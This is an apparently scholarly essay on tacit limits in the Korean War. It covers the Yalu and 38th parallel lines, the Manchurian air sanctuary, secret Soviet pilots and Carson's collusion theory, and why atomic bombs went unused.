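The river and the legal border could not physically stop forces from crossing. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu without the Americans noticing. Aircraft could cross it at will or by mistake. In August 1950 two American fighters strayed over the river and strafed an airstrip near Antung, on the Chinese side. On 8 October two others flew into Siberia and attacked a Soviet airfield about 60 miles beyond the border.

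In November Washington had to decide exactly where the limit lay. The Joint Chiefs had worried that China would take MacArthur's plan to bomb the Yalu bridges as an attack on Manchuria, but on 6 November they allowed him to bomb the Korean ends, provided that his aircraft stayed out of Manchuria. In principle the rule did not protect the bridges, since destroying either end makes a bridge unusable, but it made the bombing harder by restricting the directions from which pilots could approach. The bombers cut some of the bridges, but a large Chinese force was already in Korea, and in winter the river froze hard enough for soldiers to walk over it.

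The rule put a limit in the middle of a bridge. The river alone could not have set that limit, because a river has two banks with water between them. The planners got it from the idea that one half of the bridge was Korean and the other half Chinese. Schelling called this sort of distinction legalistic rather than legal. No law required China to treat a bomb on its half of a bridge differently from a bomb on the Korean half, but the Joint Chiefs expected it to.

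Limits that depended on distance gave Washington far more trouble. From the beginning, American aircraft had orders to stay "well clear" of the Chinese and Soviet frontiers. On 12 August bombers hit an oil storage plant at Rashin, 17 miles from the Soviet border. The State Department complained that this broke the order, but Bradley and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, thought 17 miles was far enough, and Truman sided with them. In early September American naval fighters shot down a plane that had fired on them, and a destroyer recovered the body of a crewman, a Soviet officer. When Bradley and Johnson then asked to bomb Rashin again, Acheson warned of a violent Soviet reaction, and the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur not to attack the port for the time being.

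After the raid in Siberia, the State Department proposed replacing "well clear" with a specific northern limit for aircraft, perhaps latitude 39° 30′, where the naval blockade already stopped. The Joint Chiefs rejected this because UN troops were advancing towards the border and would need air support there. So for months officials in Washington could not agree on how far aircraft should stay from the border, although they all agreed on where it was. This is some evidence for Schelling's claim that limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives.

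Law helped in one way that his argument leaves little room for. When American planes strayed, China broadcast a complaint, and the Soviet Union protested to the Security Council on China's behalf. After the raid in Siberia the Americans investigated, found that the Soviet charge was true, apologised in the Security Council and offered to pay for the damage. Because everyone accepted that there was a border, a government could admit that crossing it had been a mistake, and nobody had to treat the crossing as the end of the limit. MacArthur's line across the waist had no such procedure, and when he moved it, the move became the new policy.

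### Soldiers called volunteers

China's government drew another line by calling the soldiers it sent to Korea volunteers, though they were regulars serving in their own armies under their own commanders. Nothing physical distinguished them from other Chinese soldiers, and no law obliged the Americans to accept the name.

Schelling uses this sort of case to show how much of a limit can consist of labels. He argues that a Russian soldier is physically no more different from a Chinese one than a nuclear weapon is from other weapons, yet governments fighting limited wars care a great deal about which countries' soldiers take part. He adds that the United States would have no legal duty to take notice of Russian "volunteers" in an army fighting against it, and could choose whether to see them as Russia at war.

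There is little evidence that the word "volunteers" itself restrained Washington. On 9 October, before any Chinese units had attacked, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if China used major units in Korea, openly or covertly, he was to keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success, but not to attack anything in China without permission. Two weeks later Bradley told the British chiefs that the Americans would get out of Korea if the Chinese came in. Neither plan depended on what the Chinese called their troops. The Americans had already decided to avoid a war with China itself, and Congress never declared war. The label made avoiding that war easier by letting both governments say they weren't in one.

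### Why the armistice didn't use the parallel

By the summer of 1951 the front had settled near the parallel, a little south of it in the west and north of it elsewhere. When the armistice talks opened in July, the Chinese and North Korean delegates proposed the parallel as the dividing line. It was simple and well known, and it had been the line before the war. Schelling lists the situation before a conflict among the things that attract negotiators, and he thought the parallel had been "a powerful focus for a stalemate".

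The UN delegates refused to use the parallel as the armistice line. Their army held more ground north of it than the other side held south of it, including hills that could be defended, whereas the parallel did not follow the terrain. At first they even asked for a line north of the front, arguing that they would also be giving up their advantage in the air and at sea. In November 1951 the two sides agreed to use the line of contact, where their armies faced each other. The fighting went on until July 1953, and the final line followed the positions of that month, with each army pulling back two kilometres.

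The armistice replaced the 38th parallel, the best-known line in Korea, with a crooked one that appeared on no ordinary map. Schelling explains this in the extracts on Isegoria, where he says that with enough time and enough lawyers, negotiators could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere and in any shape. Enemies need landmarks when they can't talk, but the two sides in Korea talked for two years and could agree on a line without one.

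The line of contact was also an obvious choice, because it was the only line where both armies already stood. There were therefore two conspicuous lines, and each side preferred a different one. Players of matching games do badly in that situation. Unlike those players, the delegates could argue for months, and the side that held the better ground got more of what it wanted. The parallel's fame may have helped keep the front near it, as Schelling suggests, but tired armies with long supply lines might have stopped in the same place even if nobody had ever drawn the parallel.

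### Was it the river after all?

The Yalu was the only one of these lines that followed a river, and it was the one that the Americans respected throughout the war. A sceptic could conclude that the river explains the limit and that Schelling's expectations add nothing to the explanation. Schelling gave this view some support when he wrote that the physical shape of Korea "must have helped" to define the limits of the war, because the peninsula had water around it and a river along most of its northern edge.

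| Line | Physical mark | Legal status | What each side expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38th parallel, August 1945 | None | Surrender order, accepted by Moscow | Both expected a halt | The Soviet army stopped |
| 38th parallel, 1950 | None | Not an agreed border | Neither could count on a halt | Both sides crossed it |
| The waist | Narrow land, no single line | None | No shared expectation | Both sides passed it |
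| Limit on non-Korean troops, September 1950 | None | American orders only | China did not know of it | MacArthur dropped it within a month |
| The Yalu | River | International border | The Americans feared a wider war if they attacked across it; China at first prepared to be bombed | Chinese troops crossed south; American troops and bombers did not cross north |
| Armistice line, 1953 | None of its own | Armistice agreement | Both expected a halt | The armies stopped |

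The sceptic has to explain why the same river limited the two sides differently. China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers south across the Yalu, while the Americans, who had much the stronger air force, would not bomb the northern half of a bridge over it. The 38th parallel raises the same problem, since it was just as invisible in 1945, when an army stopped there, as in 1950, when armies crossed it. In each case the line stayed the same, but people's expectations of what would follow from crossing it differed.

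Schelling's answer to the physical explanation is that a limit usually has to correspond to something that sets it apart, and a river does this very well, but "the authority is in the expectations themselves". An attack on Manchuria would have suggested that the Americans intended to go farther, because there was no second obvious line inside China at which to stop. As a river, the Yalu was the natural place to draw the line, and fear of what lay beyond it gave the Americans a reason to keep to it.

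Physical obstacles could explain much of the limit in the strait between mainland China and Formosa (Taiwan), which Schelling also discusses. Fighting over territory between the communist and Nationalist governments stopped at the water's edge. Schelling says this was not solely because water favours the defender, and that an attack across water is a declaration that the agreement is over. But water does favour the defender, and the American navy was guarding the strait. Physical obstacles can't explain as much on the Yalu, which Chinese infantry crossed on foot.

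Explaining the lines by expectations can be circular. If the only evidence that both sides recognised a line is that neither crossed it, that recognition cannot be used to explain why the line held. There is independent evidence for the parallel in 1945, because Moscow read the order and accepted it. For the Yalu, there are records from both sides. American records from 1950 show officials working out how China would interpret an attack across the river. In telegrams of October 1950, Mao Zedong wrote that China had to be ready for American bombing of its main cities and industrial centres, and his government sought Soviet air cover for that reason. So when China entered the war, its leaders were not counting on the Yalu to keep the bombers out. If they came to count on it, they did so only after the bombers had stayed south.

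## The Manchurian air bases as a sanctuary

The bombers stayed south of the Yalu, but the air war constantly strained the rule that kept them there. From November 1950, Russian-built jet fighters took off from airfields in Manchuria, fought American planes over North Korea and flew home across the river, where the Americans had orders not to follow. The United States had the aircraft to attack those airfields but never ordered an attack.

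Weaker armies have often found places where a stronger enemy couldn't reach them. *Sanctuary in the Korean War* (Bellamy, 2012) mentions the Spanish mountains, where Napoleon's generals could not pursue guerrillas, and northwest China, where Mao's army escaped the Nationalists in 1935. American aircraft, however, could easily reach Manchuria. Bellamy, a US Air Force major, calls Korea the first and perhaps best example of a war in which political orders rather than terrain gave an enemy of the United States its sanctuary.

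### What the orders forbade, and what they cost

The Chinese town of Antung faced Sinuiju across the Yalu, and two large bridges joined them. One airstrip on the Chinese side lay about five miles from the border. American pilots could not enter Manchurian airspace, so they could not bomb the airfields, chase fighters back to them or circle round to approach a target from the north. Chinese gunners followed no matching rule. From mid-August 1950, two months before Chinese troops crossed the river, batteries in Manchuria fired at UN aircraft flying south of it. By late October they had shot down one plane and damaged another, according to Korean War Online.

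General O'Donnell, who commanded the heavy bombers, later told a Senate committee how this affected the attack on the Antung bridges. His crews could not fly over "an inch" of Manchuria. Because the river bends, the only course to the bridges that did not cross the border was a straight line from the river's southernmost bend. The Chinese could work out that line too, and they set up their guns along it. Enemy fighters flew level with the bombers on the Manchurian side, about two miles away. Just before the bombs fell, they climbed to about 30,000 feet, turned in to attack from the front, and continued the turn back across the river. O'Donnell had not seen this himself but was relying on his crews' reports.

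Anti-aircraft fire from Manchuria also forced the bombers above 20,000 feet, and on overcast days they had to attack other targets because a rule barred bombing through cloud near the border. By the end of November, after great effort, they had cut four of the twelve bridges on Korea's northern rivers.

It is harder to judge how much the sanctuary hurt the UN army as a whole. MacArthur first insisted that he had to bomb China just to keep his forces in Korea, but they stayed without the bombing. In February 1951, according to Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back*, he made a more modest claim to the Army staff, that his ground forces could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea unless he could strike the bases in Manchuria. Nobody tested that claim, because the UN army never again tried to conquer the North.

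Bellamy's explanation fits both halves of this story. He argues that the ban on attacking Manchuria did not stop Washington from reaching its goal while it wanted only to save the South. Once it set out to take the whole peninsula, it could no longer succeed without risking a war with the Soviet Union in Europe, which it wanted above all to avoid. It follows that the ban became easier to keep when Washington gave up on conquering the North.

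### How mistakes brought the rule into the open

The order not to cross the Yalu was secret when Stratemeyer gave it in July 1950, but China soon had a public statement of it. In late August, after China complained that American planes had strafed its territory, the United States told the UN Security Council (1950) that its instructions strictly prohibited aircraft from crossing the Korean frontier. It said it had no evidence of a violation and would welcome an on-site investigation. But on 31 August the American delegate, Warren Austin, announced that a plane of the 67th Fighter-Bomber Squadron might have strafed a Manchurian airstrip by mistake, according to a newspaper report from the time, *U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield* (Papers Past).

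The admission probably made the order more believable, because a government about to bomb Manchuria would have had little reason to acknowledge one stray fighter.

After two American pilots attacked a Soviet airfield in October, the United States did more than apologize and offer payment. It also relieved the commander of the air group and took disciplinary steps against both pilots. Barbour (1950), the senior American diplomat in Moscow, had urged the State Department to investigate and publish its findings. He suspected that the Soviet government was collecting incidents for later propaganda, and he wanted the American record to be clear. Punishing its own officers was a greater sacrifice for the United States than issuing a statement, so it gave Moscow better evidence that the attack had not been a test of Soviet patience.

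By November 1950 American pilots had attacked targets in Manchuria or Siberia by mistake at least three times. Korean War Online points out that China or the Soviet Union could have used any of these attacks as an excuse to widen the war, but neither did.

Later Chinese charges are harder to weigh. The Press' *U.S. Planes Over Manchuria* (1951) reported that Peking radio had alleged on 13 April 1951 that American aircraft dropped 110 bombs on Antung and its suburbs the day before, while 12 fighters machine-gunned the suburbs. The broadcast also listed flights over Manchuria on 30 and 31 March and 7 April. It did not distinguish pilots who had lost their way from pilots who had chased an enemy home against orders, and people on the ground could hardly have told the difference. Fighter pilots did have a motive to cross on purpose. If the charge about Antung was true, China did not widen the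 war after a heavy raid on one of its towns, and if it was false, China invented a reason to retaliate and then didn't use it. Either way, the limit did not depend on everyone believing that nobody had ever crossed the border.

### Hot pursuit

On 7 November 1950 MacArthur complained to the Joint Chiefs that his orders gave the enemy "a complete sanctuary for hostile air". He asked for instructions but did not ask outright to bomb the airfields or follow planes across the border. The Joint Chiefs soon favoured letting American pilots chase their attackers six or eight miles into Manchuria, which officials called "hot pursuit". Marshall approved the plan and later testified that Acheson and Truman shared his view.

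The president and his chief advisers were willing to send aircraft across the Yalu, at least a short way. They hesitated because other countries had troops in Korea and would see an American decision made without them as a breach of the alliance. In mid-November Acheson told his ambassadors to sound out several key governments. All of them objected, and Washington shelved the idea. One government feared that the Americans, by acting alone, would support the Soviet charge that the UN was only a front for the United States. One ambassador thought the members of the Atlantic alliance would dissociate themselves from the policy.

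Britain had the most to lose in Asia. Shaw, in *We Have Just About Had It*, explains that British leaders entered the Korean War partly to protect their colonies of Hong Kong and Malaya, and then feared that a wider war with China would cost them those colonies. They knew their forces in Hong Kong could not survive such a war. Britain was also much closer than the United States to Soviet nuclear forces in Europe.

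Jack Slessor, the head of the Royal Air Force, loudly criticised MacArthur's strategy, while the British Foreign Office held back until a summit in December 1950 reassured it about the alliance. Shaw concludes that the pressure they then applied together was a vital factor in Truman's decision to dismiss MacArthur.

This episode does not fit easily into an account of the limit with only two players, the number in Schelling's puzzles. In November 1950 the American expectation that mattered most was about how Britain and France would react. Expectations about the enemy still mattered because these allies feared what China and the Soviet Union would do, but those expectations influenced Washington through allied governments that could refuse their support.

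Hot pursuit would also have moved the limit from the river to an invisible line some miles beyond it. A jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers eight miles in 48 seconds, so Chinese gunners would have had less than a minute to decide whether they were watching a chase or the start of a raid. Schelling's objection to a rule of "some gas" applies here too, although the objections in the official history were about the alliance.

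While the Americans were asking about hot pursuit, the same governments were debating what to promise China. France proposed that the UN General Assembly declare the Chinese border "inviolate". The Joint Chiefs found the word unacceptable because the Chinese would take it to mean that UN forces would never cross the border, and the United States might need to cross it. Marshall agreed that China needed some reassurance, but he did not want the UN to affirm, even by implication, a sanctuary for attacking aircraft.

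The word went into a draft Security Council resolution anyway. The draft also called on Chinese forces to leave Korea, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. On 16 November Truman announced that the United States had "never at any time entertained any intention to carry hostilities into China". Britain sent its own assurance through its minister in Beijing. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador who had carried Zhou's warning in October, thought it patronising for Britain to assure China that its borders were safe.

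Chinese leaders therefore had public assurances about the border from November 1950. But the American military wanted to follow the rule without promising to keep it. In the same weeks, American diplomats were asking for permission to make exceptions, so China would have been unwise to rely on Truman's statements alone.

### A sanctuary with a condition

The State Department and the Joint Chiefs attached a condition to the sanctuary in January 1951, while preparing for a visit by the French prime minister, René Pleven. If the enemy launched large-scale air attacks on UN troops from Manchuria, the United States would bomb the bases the attacks came from. Truman told Pleven essentially what his advisers had recommended.

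Early in April the Joint Chiefs asked for authority to act on this. They received it on 6 or 7 April, according to a note in the records the State Department later published. Truman dismissed MacArthur within a week.

The British wanted a say before any such attack. At a meeting in Washington that month, Admiral Sherman, the chief of the American navy, stressed that a major air attack on UN forces would strongly affect American public opinion. Paul Nitze of the State Department then asked about an attack on Japan. The British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, could not speak for his government, but his personal feeling was "that would be it". He presumably meant that a wider war would follow.

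Acheson made the American case to the British foreign secretary in a message of 1 May, held by the National Archives as *Text of Personal Message of 1st May*. He wrote that there were many signs that a major air attack might come at any time from bases on Chinese territory. If it came, the safety of the whole force could depend on striking those bases at once, and consulting London and the other allies first would take "hours, even days". He therefore asked them to trust the United States to decide soberly, arguing that Truman and the Joint Chiefs had earned that trust by their conduct over many months. The United States did not ask for the same freedom over hot pursuit, perhaps because a pilot who broke off a chase at the river lost a target, while an army that waited for permission after a massive raid might lose its own airfields.

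The condition made the limit depend on the scale of enemy air attacks. Enemy fighters already used the Manchurian fields to attack American bombers over North Korea, and Washington tolerated that. A "major" air attack on the UN forces would end the sanctuary, but Acheson gave no number of planes or bombs. He said that nobody could anticipate the particular circumstances.

Schelling's argument suggests that a threshold of this kind should work badly, because an enemy can't see where it lies. In practice the two sides may have had a more visible line, between fighters that met bombers over North Korea and bombers that attacked troops and ports in the South. A Chinese commander could tell the two apart without a number. He would also have had to know that the threat existed, and Truman's refusal to comment in April gave China a reason to worry without telling it exactly what to avoid.

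### The Soviet pilots

Many of the pilots the Americans could not pursue into Manchuria were Soviet. Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, finds that the Soviet 64th fighter corps entered combat in November 1950, the month of the hot pursuit debate, and fought until the armistice. The political scientist Austin Carson gives higher totals than American intelligence did at the time. As John Schuessler summarises them in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a collection of reviews of Carson's book, between 40,000 and 70,000 Soviet personnel served in secret, in the air or with anti-aircraft units, and they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. Soviet records credit them with downing 1,097 enemy aircraft, though air forces tend to overstate their victories.

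Moscow kept this force within limits. Its men fought UN aircraft but did not bomb the UN army, and the Soviet government never admitted that they were there. In the first weeks of the jet war, the enemy fighters stayed near the border.

Washington knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea. In a series of memos in late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes these memos and points out that Moscow had good reason to expect the Americans to find out. So the Soviet government can't have counted on hiding its pilots from Washington, and it had more to gain by hiding them from everyone else.

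The Truman administration also kept the Soviet pilots' involvement secret, which Lineer explains by the assumptions on which Truman had gone to war. Truman had sent troops in June 1950 believing that this would prevent a third world war and that the Soviet Union would not send combat forces. His officials saw direct combat with Soviet forces as the most likely cause of such a war, and they estimated that the United States needed at least two years to prepare for one. When Soviet pilots appeared, the administration accused Moscow of "every sin except for direct combat involvement", as Lineer puts it. If Truman had announced that they were fighting, he would have had to retaliate or explain to the American public why he wasn't going to.

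Another possible motive for keeping quiet was to protect how officials had identified the pilots. The government cut intelligence matters from the published record of the 1951 Senate hearings on MacArthur's dismissal for that reason. This could explain why Washington withheld its evidence, but it explains less well why Washington never made the accusation without the evidence, when it was accusing Moscow of so much else.

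### Carson's theory of collusion

Carson first built a theory on this silence in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and extended it to other wars in *Secret Wars* (2018). He calls the silence "tacit collusion", by which he mostly means cooperation that neither side arranged or discussed.

In his account, leaders who want to keep a war limited face two dangers. Angry citizens and politicians may force them to retaliate, and the enemy may assume the worst about their intentions. Secret intervention reduces both. Moscow could help China and North Korea without provoking the American public, and by hiding its pilots it showed Washington that it did not want a larger war. Washington could send the same signal back by saying nothing about them.

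Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre. On stage, in public view, the Korean War was a local war in which the superpowers did not fight each other. Backstage they fought almost every day, and both had reasons to hide it from the public. Carson argues in his abstract that a backstage lets enemies exceed the limits of a war without creating pressure to escalate further.

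In the game of Blue and Red, Red could break a limit safely only if Blue did not notice. In Korea the United States noticed that Soviet forces had joined the air war, but the limit survived because it declined to treat this as a violation. A limit can apparently outlast a violation that both governments know about, provided that neither admits it in public. By 1951 the rule in the air over Korea had changed from keeping Soviet forces out of the war to not publicly acknowledging that they were in it.

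Schuessler reports that the theory correctly predicts both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions that Carson studies. But he and the other reviewers in the roundtable dispute several points. Schuessler sees a tension at the centre of the argument, which requires a large war to be so terrible that every great power wants to avoid it, yet so easy to fall into that they go to great lengths to prevent it. He suspects that the powers fought in secret largely because the stakes were moderate and they could accept losing, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan.

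Lineer takes the opposite view, that neither side could accept defeat in Korea. Some evidence supports Schuessler, since Bradley told the British in October 1950 that the Americans would leave Korea if China came in. Carson answers that escalation can be inadvertent. Leaders who all want to avoid a great war may still start one through a series of retaliations, so they look for anything that gives them control.

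Jessica Weeks asks why an elected leader would keep an intervention secret. Voters who do not know that their president is responding to the enemy may think he is weak, and if they find out later, they may think he deceived them. She notes that democracies have usually paired secret intervention with an open war, as Truman did in Korea, where nobody could accuse him of doing nothing. Carson accepts that hiding an intervention can make a leader look passive, but doubts that many leaders could save their careers by starting a world war.

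Weeks also observes that in Carson's account a government is more likely to keep an enemy's secret if other governments are keeping it too, which leaves open why the first government keeps it. Schelling's players face the same problem, because silence benefits each side only if the others are silent, and something has to make each side expect that.

Dan Reiter argues that China could not have hidden its entry because only a massive force could save North Korea, so the choice between open and secret war depends on how large a force is needed as well as on the fear of escalation. He also asks why a public denial matters when everyone knows it is false. Goddard adds that Carson does not explore why conventions such as the label "volunteers" exist.

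Winter-Levy mentions a partial answer from the legal scholar Alexandra Perina. Acts that a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of state practice, which is part of how international law forms. Similarly, the pilots set no open precedent for Soviet soldiers to fight Americans, because neither government acknowledged them. Lineer thinks the precedent formed anyway, because after Korea both governments accepted deniable combat between their forces as part of limited war. He sees a repeat of it in Vietnam.

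### Pusan, Japan and the fleet

The Americans who complained about the Manchurian sanctuary also had one. Supplies for the UN army came by sea, through Pusan and from bases in Japan, and enemy aircraft made no serious effort to interrupt them.

In the 1951 Senate hearings on MacArthur's dismissal, the Joint Chiefs testified that the enemy was also holding back. MacArthur's supporters could point to the Manchurian airfields that American pilots had to leave alone. The Diplomat summarises testimony, which the government kept out of the published record until the 1970s, in which the chiefs said that China had made no concerted attempt to use air power against American supply lines, even briefly. They said the Soviet Union was keeping its part small enough to avoid giving the United States a reason to escalate, although it had enough troops in reach to give the communist side a massive advantage.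 Bradley feared above all that the submarines of the Soviet Pacific Fleet would attack the ships that supplied Korea.

Because of these cuts, Americans in 1951 heard more about how the limits hurt them than about how the limits helped. The testimony may also overstate the enemy's unused strength, since, as The Diplomat notes, the chiefs may have stressed it to win their argument with MacArthur.

China's entry into the war did not immediately give the enemy the means to attack Pusan or Japan. In early November 1950 MacArthur's intelligence chief thought China could support a major attack with up to 150 aircraft, probably too few for a campaign against either.

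By the spring of 1951 American leaders thought a major air attack was a real danger. At the meeting in April, Lord Tedder, the head of the British military mission, asked how much anti-aircraft defence South Korea had, and Bradley could only promise to look into it. In his message of 1 May, Acheson treated an attack as something that might happen any day, but none came.

In a later telegram, published by the State Department, the UN Command counted 830 jet fighters, 250 piston-engined fighters, 220 light bombers and an estimated 100 jet bombers on the communist side. The total of 1,400 aircraft was more than nine times the number that MacArthur's staff had feared in 1950. The UN Command wrote that the enemy had a "broad air capability" that it had "not yet exploited". It expected any attack to come from China and Manchuria and did not believe that the enemy would use bases in the Soviet Union.

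Even with that many aircraft, China may have doubted that enough of them would get past the American fighters. Its commanders also had reason to fear for their own airfields, which the Americans had spared but could destroy. A commander who keeps his bombers at home for that reason is holding back, but he may be responding to a threat rather than following a convention, and an outside observer can't tell which.

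The evidence for a deliberate choice is stronger at sea. Bradley believed that Soviet submarines could do serious harm, and Stalin had ordered Soviet ships to stay out of the war zone. But he gave that order in the war's opening phase, before the Manchurian airfields had become an issue, so it can't have been in exchange for their safety. There is no comparable order showing that Chinese leaders spared the port of Pusan because the Americans spared Antung. The Joint Chiefs suspected that the two were connected and did not want to test this by bombing the airfields.

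## The non-use of nuclear weapons

The United States also kept its atomic bombs out of the Korean War, but it came closer to using them than the public knew. On 6 April 1951, at about the time the Joint Chiefs received conditional authority to strike the Manchurian airfields, Truman decided to send nine complete bombs across the Pacific. None was used, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Schelling thought that non-use had become a convention by the end of the 1950s, and he explained it much as he explained the river and the border. The American records from the war fit his explanation only in part, because they have a lot about stockpiles, targets and allies but little about what the enemy expected.

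### The bomb in American planning

In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988). The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only ten months earlier. It could have struck America only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

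Truman had reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president, so American generals could not use it on their own authority. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) traces this rule to his awareness of what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The armed services also did not hold complete weapons, because the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the cores needed for a nuclear explosion.

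On the first evening of the war, Truman asked Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, whether American planes could destroy the Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Nobody in the room objected. Three days later Eisenhower, who had recently retired from the Army, visited the Pentagon and urged his former subordinates to consider using one or two bombs if they could find suitable targets, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the Korean War, 1950–53*.

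Truman did not take that advice, but twice in July he sent bombers abroad carrying atomic bombs without their cores. The first group went to Britain. Prime Minister Clement Attlee suspected that Washington wanted to impress Moscow, which he thought would be wrong. His cabinet accepted the aircraft on condition that both governments presented the move as routine. The second group, ten B-29s, went to the Pacific island of Guam while the UN army was retreating towards Pusan. The *New York Times* reported the flight before it happened, and Dingman suspects that Acheson leaked the news as a signal to China.

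The signal had no visible effect. In August China moved some of its best troops to the northeast and began preparing them to fight in Korea. Dingman finds no proof that Chinese or Soviet intelligence understood what the bombers could carry. The bombers had returned home before Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu.

The most public episode came on 30 November 1950, days after the Chinese attacked in force. Truman told reporters that the use of atomic weapons had always been under active consideration, and that the commander in the field, who was then MacArthur, would be in charge of using them. The White House quickly explained that only the president could authorise the bomb, but Attlee announced that he was flying to Washington, and his talks with Truman began on 4 December.

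For the meeting, the Joint Chiefs recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using atomic weapons in Korea unless it needed them to protect an evacuation of UN forces or to prevent a "major military disaster". Truman would not give Britain a share in the decision. His generals were not asking him to use the bomb. After visiting the front, Collins said publicly that he saw no need for it. Even Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers that would have carried it, opposed using it in Korea.

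In April 1951 Truman went further than he had before. He told Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that enemy planes were parked wingtip to wingtip on Manchurian airfields, that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok, and that Moscow might be about to attack the UN army from the air and cut it off from Japan by sea. Truman said he was not giving the Air Force permission to drop the bombs and would consult a committee of senior officials before doing so. Dean then arranged to transfer nine complete bombs.

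By the next day the alarm had begun to fade, and the bombers had orders to wait on Guam. The timing suggests Truman may have had a second motive for sending them. On the same day he discussed dismissing MacArthur, and Republicans were accusing him of weakness. Dingman shows that domestic politics had probably influenced the Guam flight the previous summer too.

Meanwhile, staff officers were working out how to use the bomb on a battlefield. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons* describes a 1951 study of where and when to use it against Chinese troops. The planners learned the positions and sizes of Chinese units partly from a defector. They chose the area and height of the explosions, allowed for the position of friendly troops, and listed possible failings in the plan. That October, in Operation Hudson Harbor, single B-29s flew from Okinawa to North Korea carrying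 dummy atomic bombs or conventional ones. The exercises disappointed the planners, and in military studies during the first two years of the war the bomb remained a last resort against catastrophe.

That changed as the armistice talks dragged on. General Mark Clark, who took over the UN command in 1952, was more aggressive than Ridgway had been, and by 1953 the US government had plans for a wider war that included nuclear air strikes. On 20 June 1953, five weeks before the armistice, Eisenhower began to hand operational nuclear weapons to the military.

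His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later claimed that nuclear threats had ended the war. In 1956 he told *Life* magazine that he had given Beijing an "unmistakable warning" in 1953. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), an essay on the Asian crises behind Schelling's ideas, notes that Dulles called his success "a pretty fair inference" and conceded that nobody could be sure without evidence of how the enemy had made its decisions. Historians still disagree about his claim. Stalin died in March 1953, when Dulles said he had made the threat, so the order of events can't show whether the threat or Stalin's death moved China to settle.

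### Why the bombs stayed unused

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, summarised four reasons for the restraint in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (Brodie, 1965). First, the stockpile was small. Second, officers underestimated what atomic bombs could do to targets such as bridges. Third, Washington believed that the attack on South Korea was a feint and that it had to save its bombs for a Soviet attack on Europe. Fourth, allies objected, especially Britain. Brodie thought the first three reasons could never apply again.

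The small US stockpile explains the non-use of nuclear weapons better in 1950 than in 1953. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019), a study of how countries without nuclear weapons confront countries that have them, gives the stockpile as 299 warheads in 1950, 438 in 1951, 841 in 1952 and 1,169 in 1953. The nine bombs Truman released were about 2 percent of the 1951 stockpile. But in 1950 LeMay's planners thought they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission, so they had good reason to resist any use of the bomb that was unlikely to be decisive.

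In July 1950 a Pentagon study argued that atomic weapons were more useful as an unused deterrent than they would be in Korea, where nobody could predict the results. Officers doubted that a bomb exploding in the air would do much to small, scattered units. Truman shared this worry and told Dean that the bombs must not be wasted on indecisive attacks inside Korea.

Good targets for an atomic bomb were scarce partly because of the other limit, the order that kept American pilots south of the Yalu. Rows of parked aircraft would have been an excellent target, but they were in Manchuria. South of the river, the bomb had few targets that ordinary bombing could not destroy. If the enemy had launched the great air attack that Truman feared, both limits would probably have come under pressure on the same day, since he had moved the bombs for use in that case.

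There is strong evidence that concern about allies discouraged the United States from using the bomb. In mid-November 1950 State Department officials considered using it and decided against it because they thought it would shatter the unity of the UN, cost the United States respect in Asia and perhaps bring war with China. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a senior official who wanted to exploit the American lead, called the bomb the country's "political ace". Acheson answered that it was a "political liability" and that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets. Attlee's trip to Washington had already shown how frightened they were.

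Fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation explains less of the American restraint. Officials knew that Moscow's ability to strike American cities was growing, but it was still small. CIA director Walter Bedell Smith even told the National Security Council that the American lead was a wasting asset, and that the country should use it before the Soviet stockpile grew large enough for Moscow to risk an atomic war. Officials had more reason to fear what the Soviet army might do in Europe.

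Moral revulsion is harder to trace. Dingman writes that Truman and Eisenhower were both sensitive to the indiscriminate destruction that atomic weapons caused, but ranked them as the most powerful weapons they could use. The silence after Truman's first order for atomic plans doesn't suggest that his advisers thought the subject forbidden. The strongest sign of revulsion came from outside the government. Brodie points out that a few words from Truman at a press conference brought a British prime minister across the Atlantic, and that hardly anyone thought this odd. A new kind of conventional bomb would not have prompted that trip. Using or even mentioning atomic weapons was therefore politically damaging for Washington, whatever its own officials felt about them.

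The limit also depended on how badly the war was going. The Joint Chiefs wanted to tell Attlee that a "major military disaster" would be an exception, and one could have occurred in December 1950 if the retreat had turned into a rout. Avey argues that nuclear powers refrain from using their weapons when the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, and that an enemy without such weapons tries to keep it that way. This is easier for a weak country, because it poses less danger. China had a large army, but it could not threaten the United States outside the peninsula, and one of its marshals estimated that its divisions had at most a tenth of the firepower of American ones. Its leaders belittled the bomb in public but took it seriously in private, and sought Soviet support partly to make an American attack less likely.

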